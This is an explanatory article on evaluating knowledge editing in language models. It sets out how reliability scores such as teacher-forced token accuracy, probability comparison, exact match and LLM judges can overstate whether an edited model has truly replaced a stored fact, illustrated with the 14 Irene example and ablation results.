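# Why common scores overstate how much an edit changes a language model's stored fact

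## What it means to edit a fact and to check that the edit worked

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a given text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it. Unless it is given documents, whatever it recalls about the world comes from its weights, the numbers set by training. Errors in the training text end up in the weights, and answers that were once right become outdated. Retraining the model would fix both problems, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training one model, LLaMA, took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost more than 2.4 million dollars.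 Editing is meant to correct a single answer without the cost of retraining.

People usually edit a model's stored fact to correct or update it. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, also count unlearning, which aims to stop a model from producing a piece of private or harmful information, as a related form of model editing. Safety researchers also implant facts they know to be false to see how a model behaves once it treats them as true. An edit that serves one of these purposes can fail another, because each requires something different of the edit.

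### What a stored fact is

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). They can't read the triple directly from the model's weights, so they give the model the subject and relation as an unfinished sentence and see whether it continues with the object. If it does, they conventionally say that the model stores the fact.

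This definition is behavioural and rather narrow. It even depends on direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that the association from the Space Needle to Seattle counts as separate from the one from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

The same paper reports the best-known attempt to locate such a fact in the model. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on each factual prompt in three ways: normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state matters for recall. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token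 of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect ran through the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, and little through attention, which moves information between positions. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model work like a lookup table that takes a subject and returns its properties.

The lookup-table picture remains a hypothesis, though several of the most popular editors depend on it. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) still described how these models retrieve and use stored knowledge as unresolved.

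### The edit and its objective

The running example comes from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The question, $x$, is "What is the name of the person who discovered 14 Irene?" 14 Irene is an asteroid, which the British astronomer John Russell Hind discovered in 1851. The unedited model answered "Aubert", so "Aubert" is the old answer, $y_{old}$, and "John Russell Hind" is the edit target, $y_{new}$. The model's weights are $\theta$ before the edit and $\theta'$ after it, and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$.

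The model had more than the discoverer's name wrong when it answered "Aubert". When Gu and colleagues had it write background passages to support its answer, one passage described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years and Aubert's discovery as a breakthrough in the field. Replacing the name is therefore a much smaller change than getting the model to treat 14 Irene as an asteroid, and a test that checks only the name cannot distinguish between these changes.

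What does an editor actually optimise? Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, give the basic objective in a form that, in the present notation, comes to minimising

$$-\log P_{\theta'}(y_{new} \mid x) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid u)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid u)\,\big]$$

where $u$ is some unrelated text. The first term shrinks as the edited model gives the target a higher probability after the question. The second is a measure of how far the edited model's predictions on unrelated text have drifted from the original ones (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions), and $\lambda$ sets how much drift is acceptable. Editors differ a good deal in how they deal with drift. Raising the probability of the target after a given prompt is common to nearly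 all of them.

The old answer does not appear in this formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities after one prompt cannot add up to more than one. If "John Russell Hind" rises to 0.95 after the question, "Aubert" can have at most 0.05 there. The formula does not guarantee that "Aubert" will also be unlikely after a different prompt, such as one that mentions both names. Only a test can show whether the edit carries over to that prompt.

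### The editors

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their lookup-table hypothesis. ROME changes one feed-forward matrix in the middle of the model. It uses the internal state at the end of the subject's name as a key, searches for an output vector that makes the model produce the edit target, and then adjusts the matrix so that the key retrieves that vector. The search runs on the prompt with different random texts placed before it, so that the edit does not depend on one exact context. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME to MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass.

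*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard to this family of methods. It uses 100,000 Wikipedia triples to estimate the keys of the knowledge it should preserve, then removes from each weight change the part that would alter the output for those keys. This is meant to leave the preserved facts unchanged, but the protection is approximate because the triples cover only a sample of the model's knowledge and the method treats small effects as zero.

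RLEdit and UltraEdit start from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training on the new answer would push the weights. RLEdit, by Li and colleagues, trains a second network to turn that gradient into a weight update, and uses reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits so that the second network can cope with a model that earlier edits have already altered. UltraEdit, from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, needs no second network. It computes the update in one step from an internal state and its gradient, after rescaling both with running statistics from past edits. (Gu and Huang are also the first two authors of the paper that supplies the 14 Irene example, so they are in part testing their own editor there.)

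The usual baseline is plain fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new answer, but it has not always been tested fairly. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), existing implementations train on one edit until the model learns it before moving to the next, so later edits can easily overwrite earlier ones. Normal fine-tuning instead cycles through all the examples in small batches.

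GRACE and WISE leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE, the method of Hartvigsen and colleagues, adds a codebook to one layer. The codebook stores the internal state that a question produces, together with a replacement output. When a later input produces a state close enough to the stored one, GRACE uses the replacement. WISE copies one feed-forward matrix and edits the copy. It then sends each question through either the copy or the original, depending on how much the two matrices' outputs differ for that question.

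### Two datasets and three criteria

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) introduced the first, ZsRE, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, which used crowd-sourced questions to turn the extraction of relations from text into a reading-comprehension task. Editing researchers now use it as a source of questions with answers to install in a model. Each question comes with an unrelated question and a paraphrase. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes the paraphrases as made by back-translation, meaning translation into another language and back. The 14 Irene question is from ZsRE. The dataset's edit targets are generally true, which suits a test of correcting errors but means that the model may already get them partly right before any edit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*,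 by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), an unedited Llama-3-8B already scored 37 percent on the ZsRE edits.

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released with ROME, avoids this by using false targets that the unedited model rates as unlikely. One of its 21,919 records changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, an example used in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Each edit typically comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for whom the old answer is correct and should stay.

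*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the three usual criteria. Reliability, which many papers call efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model answers the original question with the edit target. Generalization is the same share for rewordings of the question, such as "Who discovered 14 Irene?" Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated questions on which the edit leaves the model's output unchanged. *HoReN* (2026) still reports all three.

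Reliability alone would be a poor guide to whether an edit worked. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on CounterFact edits, efficacy reached 100 percent, but the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83 percent to about 10 percent. The model had learned the new answer but also gave it for nearly all the neighbouring subjects. A locality test catches this only if its unrelated questions are close enough to the edited fact. The questions in ZsRE come from across the range of possible facts, and Meng and colleagues found that they are not a sensitive measure of damage.

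On ZsRE, the old answer doesn't affect the reliability and generalization scores, which depend only on whether the model produces the target. CounterFact counts an edit as a success when the target becomes more probable than the old answer after the same prompt. This is a better comparison, but Meng and colleagues warned in the MEMIT paper that it shows an edit only "at a superficial level".

### One edit or thousands

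In single editing, each edit starts from a fresh copy of the original model, as in the main controlled experiments of *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). In sequential editing, which some papers call lifelong editing, the edits pile up in one model. The difference is enormous. Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B on ZsRE and measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the edits accumulated:

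| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| WISE | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

MEMIT scored 96.7 percent after its developers inserted 10,000 ZsRE edits into GPT-J in a single pass, so the number of edits is not the whole problem. Later editors do better when edits are made in sequence. Fang and colleagues reported 94 percent for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 ZsRE edits, against 2 percent for ROME. Suresh and Hariharan also reported 94 percent for AlphaEdit, and found that its performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

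Sequential editing makes it hard to measure how deeply an edit changes a stored fact, because a poor result can mean either that the edit never worked or that later edits damaged it. Gu and colleagues reasonably chose this setting for their 2026 tests because it is closer to practical use, but a poor result in those tests could have either cause.

### Saying, preferring and erasing

Suppose that after an edit, the model answers the 14 Irene question with "John Russell Hind". One might conclude at least three things from this answer.

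The most modest claim is that the model can produce the target, meaning that it writes Hind's name in response to the question and perhaps also to a rewording.

A stronger conclusion is that the model prefers the target to the old answer, so it would pick "John Russell Hind" if given a choice between that name and "Aubert". Producing the target is some evidence for this, because the model has at least favored Hind's name after that one question. But a question that contains both names is a different prompt, which the edit objective did not cover.

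The strongest claim is that the old answer is gone, so that no rewording, added context or inspection of the model's internals will recover "Aubert". This is very hard to establish, because a single successful recovery refutes it and a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

The three do not always occur together in practice, sometimes by design. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, so whatever produced "Aubert" is still there and still handles any input outside the codebook's reach. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GRACE still had a reliability of 0.93 after 1,000 edits but a generalization score of 0.08, meaning that the model usually gave the target answer to the exact question but hardly ever to a paraphrase. A model can also lose the old answer without gaining the new one. For example, a model wrecked by a thousand ROME edits may well have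 stopped saying "Aubert", but it will not say "John Russell Hind".

How much this matters depends on what the edit is for. Someone correcting the discoverer of an asteroid needs the model to prefer Hind, but can accept some trace of Aubert in the weights. Someone removing a home address needs it erased. A safety researcher who implants a false fact needs the model to keep preferring it in every situation the experiment creates, including those that give reason to doubt it. To judge from a score whether an edit worked, one therefore has to know whether the test measures saying, preferring or erasing.

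## How each score is computed and where it is too generous

Most papers on knowledge editing report one of four scores. They usually use teacher-forced token accuracy on ZsRE and a comparison of two probabilities on CounterFact. The other two, exact match and LLM-as-judge scores, are based on text that the edited model generates on its own. The same edited model can get 75 percent on one score and zero on another.

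All four depend on how a language model assigns probability to an answer several tokens long. If the edit target $y_{new}$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its probability after the question $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$P_{\theta'}(y_{new} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$, so each factor is the probability of the correct next token given that the earlier tokens are correct. When the model writes its own answer, its earlier tokens may be wrong.

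### Teacher-forced token accuracy

To compute this score, the tester appends the whole target to the question and runs the model once over the combined text. At every position in the answer the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the tester checks whether the target's token ranks first. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, first work out the share of correct tokens in each answer $i$:

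$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\Big[y_t = \arg\max_v P_{\theta'}(v \mid x_i, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reported score is the average of $a_i$ over all $N$ edits.

Suppose an edited model behaves as follows on the 14 Irene question. The probabilities and the name's split into four tokens are invented.

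| Text before the token | Target token | Its probability | Top-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question | John | 0.05 | Aub |
| the question + "John" | Russell | 0.50 | Russell |
| the question + "John Russell" | H | 0.70 | H |
| the question + "John Russell H" | ind | 0.95 | ind |

Three of the four tokens rank first, so the edit scores 75 percent. But in free generation, the model starts with its own top-ranked token. Here it would begin with "Aub", continue with "ert" and give the old answer, so the edit would score zero.

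Teacher-forced token accuracy can be too generous because later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that a model that has just read "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. They also had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 of the unrelated questions in ZsRE, and a second model judged whether each response agreed with the dataset's answer. Token accuracy was 40.6 percent when the response agreed and 37.6 percent when it didn't, so on these questions the score barely depended on whether the model knew the answer.

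The same effect raises scores on edit targets before any edit is made. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 20 percent under teacher forcing on false targets, such as the claim that jazz was created in Indonesia. A teacher-forced score therefore means little unless the paper also gives the unedited model's score.

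A high token accuracy also hides how many whole answers are wrong. Suppose a paper reports 0.9 on four-token targets. If errors are independent, the model gets all four tokens right in $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ of its answers. Without assuming independence, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 0.60, if every faulty answer has exactly one wrong token, to 0.90, if every faulty answer has all four wrong. Since the later tokens are easier, errors probably fall mostly on the first token, which would put the true share towards the low end. Single-token targets don't have this problem.

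A stricter variant gives credit only when every target token ranks first. Kwon and colleagues note that ROME's own check works this way. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its top-ranked token, this variant gives the same result as letting the model generate freely and cutting off its output at the target's length. If "John" ranks first after the question, the model would have written "John" anyway, so supplying it changes nothing, and the same is true of each later token. Supplying the correct prefix therefore inflates token accuracy only because token accuracy also gives partial credit.

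Papers don't always make clear whether they score each answer as all-or-nothing or average over its tokens. Gu and colleagues list one of their scores as exact match with teacher forcing, which sounds all-or-nothing. But they report 45.74 percent for the unedited model on 1,000 cases, and all-or-nothing scoring would give a multiple of 0.1 percent, so they evidently averaged over tokens.

### The probability comparison used on CounterFact

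The tester appends the false target and the true answer it should replace to the prompt in turn, and records the probabilities of their tokens. Kwon and colleagues compare the average log-probability per token, so that an edit passes if

$$\frac{\log P_{\theta'}(y_{new} \mid x)}{T} \;>\; \frac{\log P_{\theta'}(y_{old} \mid x)}{S}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the target and $S$ is the number in the old answer. The score is the share of edits that pass.

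The invented model above fails this test, as it should. If "Aub" has probability 0.60 and "ert" then has 0.95, the geometric mean probability per token is about 0.75 for the old answer and about 0.36 for the target.

The test checks only whether the target is more probable than the old answer, so an edit can pass when both are improbable. Suppose the target and the old answer are one token each, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 after the edit. The edit counts as a success, though 97 percent of the probability lies on other tokens and the model would write neither answer. Gu and colleagues also compute the likelihood margin, the difference between the two log-probabilities, which measures how far ahead the target is. But the margin doesn't measure how probable either answer is. It is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ both for 0.02 against 0.01 and for 0.60 against 0.30.

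Averaging per token creates another problem when the answers differ in length. Suppose the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", which has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.9. The old answer is one token with a probability of 0.05. The full target has a probability of about 0.015, so the model is over three times as likely to produce the old answer. But the target's geometric mean per token is about 0.35, which is higher than 0.05, so the edit passes. The last three tokens raise the mean even though only the first depends on the fact. Liu and colleagues describe the test once with an average and once with a plain product of the probabilities, which would give opposite results here. The product, however, is biased towards short answers.

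A model can evidently pass the comparison without being able to give the answer. When Liu and colleagues looked at CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects, an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered some of them inconsistently with the dataset. On 81.2 percent of those, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit target. The comparison can also be more lenient than token accuracy. After Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2 with MEMIT, the edits scored 0.83 on paraphrases by the comparison and 0.44 by teacher-forced token accuracy.

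This is still the only one of the four scores that uses the old answer. But each answer is tested after the question in a separate run, so the two never appear together in the model's input. The old answer also comes from the dataset, and in the same sample of neighbouring questions, the unedited model's responses matched the dataset only 51 percent of the time. If edited facts are similar to their neighbours in this respect, the score often compares the target with an answer the model never gave. Gu and colleagues avoid this by using the unedited model's own answer in their margin.

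### Exact match on free generation

For exact match, the tester gives the model only the question. With greedy decoding, the token it writes at position $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The only difference from teacher forcing is that $\hat{y}_{<j}$, the model's own text so far, has replaced the correct prefix. One wrong token can now throw off everything after it. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the complete output for edit $i$, the score is the share of outputs identical to their targets:

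$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_{new,i}\big]$$

The score depends heavily on where the output ends. Some testers stop the model once it has written as many tokens as the target has, which gives away the length of the answer. Others let it run until it produces a stop token, such as a line break or an end-of-text marker. *The Mirage of Model Editing* gives examples of outputs that match the target perfectly if cut at the target's length, but continue past it. One edited model, asked for the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, gave the target, "Mary Kom", and then added a sentence about boxers qualifying for the Olympics. Another output, in response to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, started with the correct "April 1st" but then stated that this date ends at noon on April 2nd.

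Edited models run on like this because the editing objective raises the probability of the target's tokens and has no term for what comes next, unless the developer adds an end marker to the target. The continuation can be harmless, but it can also bring back the old answer. For instance, an invented output such as "John Russell Hind is often named, but it was Aubert" would get full marks if it were cut off early.

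Some papers use a looser match and count an edit as successful if the target appears anywhere in the output. Jung and colleagues do this with a limit of 16 new tokens, and acknowledge that the target can appear by accident. In one of their examples, a model had received 1,000 edits with WISE, one of which changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canada. When asked the question about Strayer, the model repeated "Canada" several times, which counts as a success under their rule, but it gave the same answer when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

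### LLM-as-judge scoring

The last score hands the decision to a second language model. The judge receives the question, the edit target and the edited model's output, and replies with one of two verdicts. If $J$ is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i,\, y_{new,i},\, \hat{y}_i)$$

Everything specific to the method is in $J$, the choice of judge and its instructions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* uses GPT-4o-mini with a long prompt that works through a question about Barack Obama's children. An answer is correct if it contains the important information in the target and nothing that contradicts it, so the judge should accept the two names in either order or in a full sentence. "Malia" alone is incorrect, and so is a list that adds a third child called Susan. The prompt also instructs the judge to fail an answer that repeats itself, even if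 every repetition is right. Jung and colleagues use GPT-4o with a much shorter prompt, which describes the judge as a strict grader and instructs it to decide whether the output matches the target in meaning. This prompt has no rule about repetition, so the judge could accept or reject the string of "Canada"s, which would break an explicit rule of the first prompt.

The length of the output being scored matters too. Gu and colleagues adopt the longer prompt but object that edit targets typically have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may read up to 512. Their own results suggest that this has a large effect. A judge should pass any output identical to the target, so on the same outputs it should pass at least as many edits as exact match does. For RLEdit, however, exact match passed 72.5 percent and the judge 58.9 percent. The most likely explanation is that the exact-match test used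 a shorter stretch of each output, while the judge also read later text that spoiled the answer. "Exact match" in a results table may therefore mean a match on truncated output.

Judges are also slow. Gu and colleagues found that teacher forcing took about three seconds and free generation with exact match just under two minutes, while judging would have taken almost eleven hours if they had run the requests one at a time instead of 100 in parallel. This partly explains why teacher forcing is still so common.

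### Where the generosity comes from

The scores differ in what the tester gives away, in whether a partly right answer earns anything, and in what happens to the old answer:

| Score | Correct prefix | Length of the answer | Partial credit | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced token accuracy | given | given | yes | ignored |
| CounterFact comparison | given | given | no, but any lead is enough | scored in a separate run |
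| Exact match or judge, output cut to the target's length | withheld | given | no | ignored |
| Exact match or judge, full output | withheld | withheld | no | ignored |

The entries for judges assume instructions like those in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. A laxer prompt could bring partial credit back.

Any of the four scores can also be too generous if the tester reuses the prompt on which the editor trained, because the tester chooses the prompt separately from the scoring rule. *The Mirage of Model Editing* varies the prompt by putting a short instruction to answer the question in front of it. Jung and colleagues change the prompt more, editing with an unfinished sentence, "jazz was created in the country of", and testing with a question in the model's official chat format. Testing with paraphrases also helps, but most paraphrases keep the subject's name. ROME, for example, ties the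 new answer to that name, so its edit may carry over to "Who discovered 14 Irene?" mainly because the question still contains "14 Irene".

A careful tester can remove most of these faults by letting the model write freely, reading the whole output, marking it right or wrong as a whole, and changing the prompt. But the test still never compares the old answer with the new one, and the judge is not given the old answer. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it outputs only the most probable token at each step. Suppose one edited model gives the target's first token a probability of 0.51 and the old answer's 0.49, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Provided both complete the name correctly, they produce identical text and get identical scores. Yet in the first model the edit has made the target only slightly more likely than the old answer, and a slightly different prompt could reverse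 that.

### Why a test should not resemble the training objective

The first term of the editing objective, often called the editing loss, is a sum over positions by the product rule above:

$$-\log P_{\theta'}(y_{new} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The terms on the right contain the same probabilities that are used to compute teacher-forced accuracy, on the same prompt and with the same correct prefixes. No term in the sum is negative, so if the total falls below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, every term is below $\log 2$ as well. Each target token then has a probability above one half, so no other token can outrank it, and teacher-forced accuracy on that prompt must be 100 percent. In the main experiments of Jung and colleagues, the average editing loss fell from 2.89 in the first pass over an edit to 0.58 in the third. Some edits had a higher loss than this average,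 but it shows that ordinary training can bring the loss low enough to guarantee a perfect score.

A perfect score therefore mostly shows that the optimisation worked. The model could have come to treat Hind as the discoverer of 14 Irene, or it could merely have tied the string "14 Irene" to his name. The score can't distinguish these cases because both give a low loss, and the score is computed from the same probabilities as the loss.

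Free generation from the same prompt does not remove this problem. When every target token ranks first given the correct prefix, the model writes the target on its own, so an exact match is also guaranteed once the output is cut to the target's length. To learn anything new, the tester has to change the input or look at text the loss did not cover, such as whatever follows the target.

Failing a teacher-forced test on the training prompt is far more informative than passing it. A model that can't produce the target there either never learned the edit or has since lost it. Teacher forcing is therefore a reasonable first check, in sequential editing, of whether later edits have overwritten earlier ones.

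### Errors in the other direction

The scores can also make an edit look worse than it is. Exact match is the clearest case. It marks "MIT" wrong when the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and "The asteroid was discovered by John Russell Hind" wrong when the target is only the name. Liu and colleagues looked at prompts where a judge had found the unedited model's response consistent with the dataset. A strict match on the whole answer succeeded on 0.5 percent of these prompts in ZsRE and 35.7 percent in CounterFact. The gap is probably related to format, because CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences that the answer completes, while ZsRE's are questions, which a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence.

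The format of an answer also affects its score under teacher forcing. A model that would reply "It was John Russell Hind" ranks "It" first where the tester expects "John", then gets the other three tokens right. It scores 75 percent, the same as the invented model that answered "Aubert". A middling token accuracy can come from a right answer in the wrong form, or from a wrong answer when the rest of the expected answer is easy to predict.

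Editing can also raise a score by teaching the model a style of answering. When Liu and colleagues applied 2,000 ZsRE edits with MEMIT at its standard setting, token accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.5 to 43.4 percent, and strict matches rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. Nothing in the edits should have improved the model's knowledge of those facts. A plausible explanation is that the 2,000 short answers taught the model to start with the answer. If so, some of the gain on the edited questions has the same cause, and comparing against the unedited model's score does not remove that part of the gain.

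Judges avoid most of the trouble with wording, but they can be too harsh in other ways. A judge told to fail repeated answers penalises poor control over when to stop, which is a real defect in a product but gives little evidence of which answer the model has stored. The same is true of an irrelevant sentence after a correct name. If the extra text names Aubert, however, it bears directly on whether the edit worked. A verdict of "incorrect" does not distinguish these two cases, so someone has to read the outputs.

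Finally, an edited model may pick out the target when given the candidate answers side by side, yet not produce it in free generation. Gu and colleagues call this surface failure. All the scores based on free generation count these edits as failures.

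## Experiments that change one scoring choice at a time

When two papers disagree about how well an editor works, they may have used different models, questions or scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* separates these causes by scoring the same edits in two ways, then moving from one to the other in steps.

### The same edits under two scoring schemes

The study uses ZsRE, CounterFact and a new dataset, QAEdit. QAEdit has 19,249 questions from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (OpenAI's set of short factual questions). For each model, the researchers kept only the QAEdit questions that it got wrong before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715. The edit target is the original collection's answer, so each edit corrects a wrong answer instead of introducing a false one. For example, the target for a question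 about whom Grete Stern married is "Horacio Coppola".

They tested six editors: ROME (in a corrected version called R-ROME), MEMIT, GRACE, WISE, MEND and FT-M. MEND trains a second network to turn an edit's gradient into a weight change. FT-M is plain fine-tuning with the loss computed only on the answer. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND doesn't work with Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 combinations of editor and model. Each test made a single edit, so damage from later edits can't explain a low score.

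Scoring an edit takes four choices, and editing research usually makes them differently from research on question answering:

| Choice | Editing research | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the question alone | the question with a short instruction |
| Generation | teacher forcing | free generation |
| Truncation | at the target's length | at a stop token, such as a full stop or line break |
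| Metric | share of matching tokens | verdict of an LLM judge |

Averaged over the 17 combinations, the results were:

| Dataset | Reliability, editing settings | Reliability, question-answering settings | Generalization, editing settings | Generalization, question-answering settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

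Harder questions can't explain the fall in scores, because QAEdit and ZsRE have the same reliability under the editing settings, and both older datasets lose more than 40 points (a point is 0.01) when only the scoring changes.

Results vary widely between editors, though. Under the question-answering settings, GRACE never scores above 0.04 for reliability, and WISE ranges from 0.02 to 0.52. Without these two editors, which leave the model's original weights unchanged, the averages would be 0.64 on ZsRE, 0.78 on CounterFact and 0.56 on QAEdit. Those averages are still far below the near-perfect scores in the literature, but most edits by the other four editors pass the stricter scoring.

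This gap between GRACE and ROME nearly disappears under the editing settings. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, GRACE scores 0.999 and ROME 0.987 under those settings, compared with 0.018 and 0.691 under the question-answering settings.

### From one scheme to the other in steps

To see which choice matters most, the researchers took Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied one setting while holding the others fixed. Put in order, their results lead from one scheme to the other. Each row below keeps the changes of the rows above it and adds one more:

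| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (editing settings) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add the instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Generate freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Use a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

They also made the last three changes without the instruction:

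| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (editing settings) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Generate freely | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Use a judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |

The instruction only asks the model to answer the question and marks where the question and answer begin. Adding it lowers the scores of four of the editors by 5 to 7 points, but GRACE's score drops by almost 59. The extra words evidently move the model's internal state too far from the one in GRACE's codebook. GRACE still scores 0.412 under teacher forcing, but this is mostly partial credit. When the model has to write the answer itself, the same prompt gives 0.036, and the model behaves almost as if nobody had edited it.

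Replacing teacher forcing with free generation makes little difference for ROME and FT-M on the exact prompt used for the edit. ROME drops from 0.985 to 0.967 and FT-M doesn't drop at all, because nearly all the target tokens already rank first. WISE, the weakest editor at this point, drops from 0.908 to 0.765. With the instruction added, the loss grows to 8 points for ROME, 14 for FT-M and 25 for WISE. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores most when the edit has partly failed.

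Using the judge lowers scores less. Both metrics are computed on outputs cut at the target's length, so the judge mainly removes credit for incomplete answers. MEMIT's score drops from 0.929 to 0.886 without the instruction and from 0.786 to 0.704 with it.

Scores fall most when the output is no longer truncated and runs until the model stops on its own. Without the instruction, ROME falls from 0.954 to 0.478 and FT-M from 1.000 to 0.202. With it, ROME falls from 0.783 to 0.556 and FT-M from 0.751 to 0.528. The instruction makes the model less likely to begin with the target but more likely to stop afterwards, and the second effect is larger for every editor except GRACE. The effect of truncation therefore depends on the instruction, and for ROME it is 48 points without the instruction and 23 with it.

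*The Mirage of Model Editing* names teacher forcing and truncation as the main causes of inflated scores, but truncation appears to matter considerably more in its figures. Of the 43 points that ROME loses on the path with the instruction, 23 come from removing truncation, 8 from replacing teacher forcing with free generation, 7 from the judge and 5 or 6 from the instruction. On the path without the instruction, removing truncation accounts for nearly all of the loss.

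The comparisons between rows are more reliable than the absolute scores because only one scoring choice changes at a time. The final row of the first table uses the same settings as the main experiment, yet ROME scores 0.556 there and 0.691 in the main experiment. With 3,000 questions, chance would explain a difference of about two points, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

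### The right answer, then something else

The FT-M result shows the problem most clearly. The judge accepted every answer when it was given only as many tokens as the target has, but only one in five when it was given the whole output. Because the models used greedy decoding, both outputs began with the same words. So in about 80 percent of these edits, the model wrote the target and then added something that made the judge reject the answer.

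One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Others continued with irrelevant or false statements. The paper gives examples of these continuations but doesn't count them.

Running on like this makes the edited model less useful, but it is weak evidence that the old answer survives. A model that repeats Röntgen's name shows no sign of returning to its pre-edit answer. Some of the false continuations may well contain the old answer, but the score can't show how many, because QAEdit has no field for the old answer and the judge compares the output only with the target. The fall from 1.000 to 0.202 therefore shows that the edited model is bad at giving a clean answer. Finding out whether it still prefers the old answer requires a test that offers it both the old and the new.

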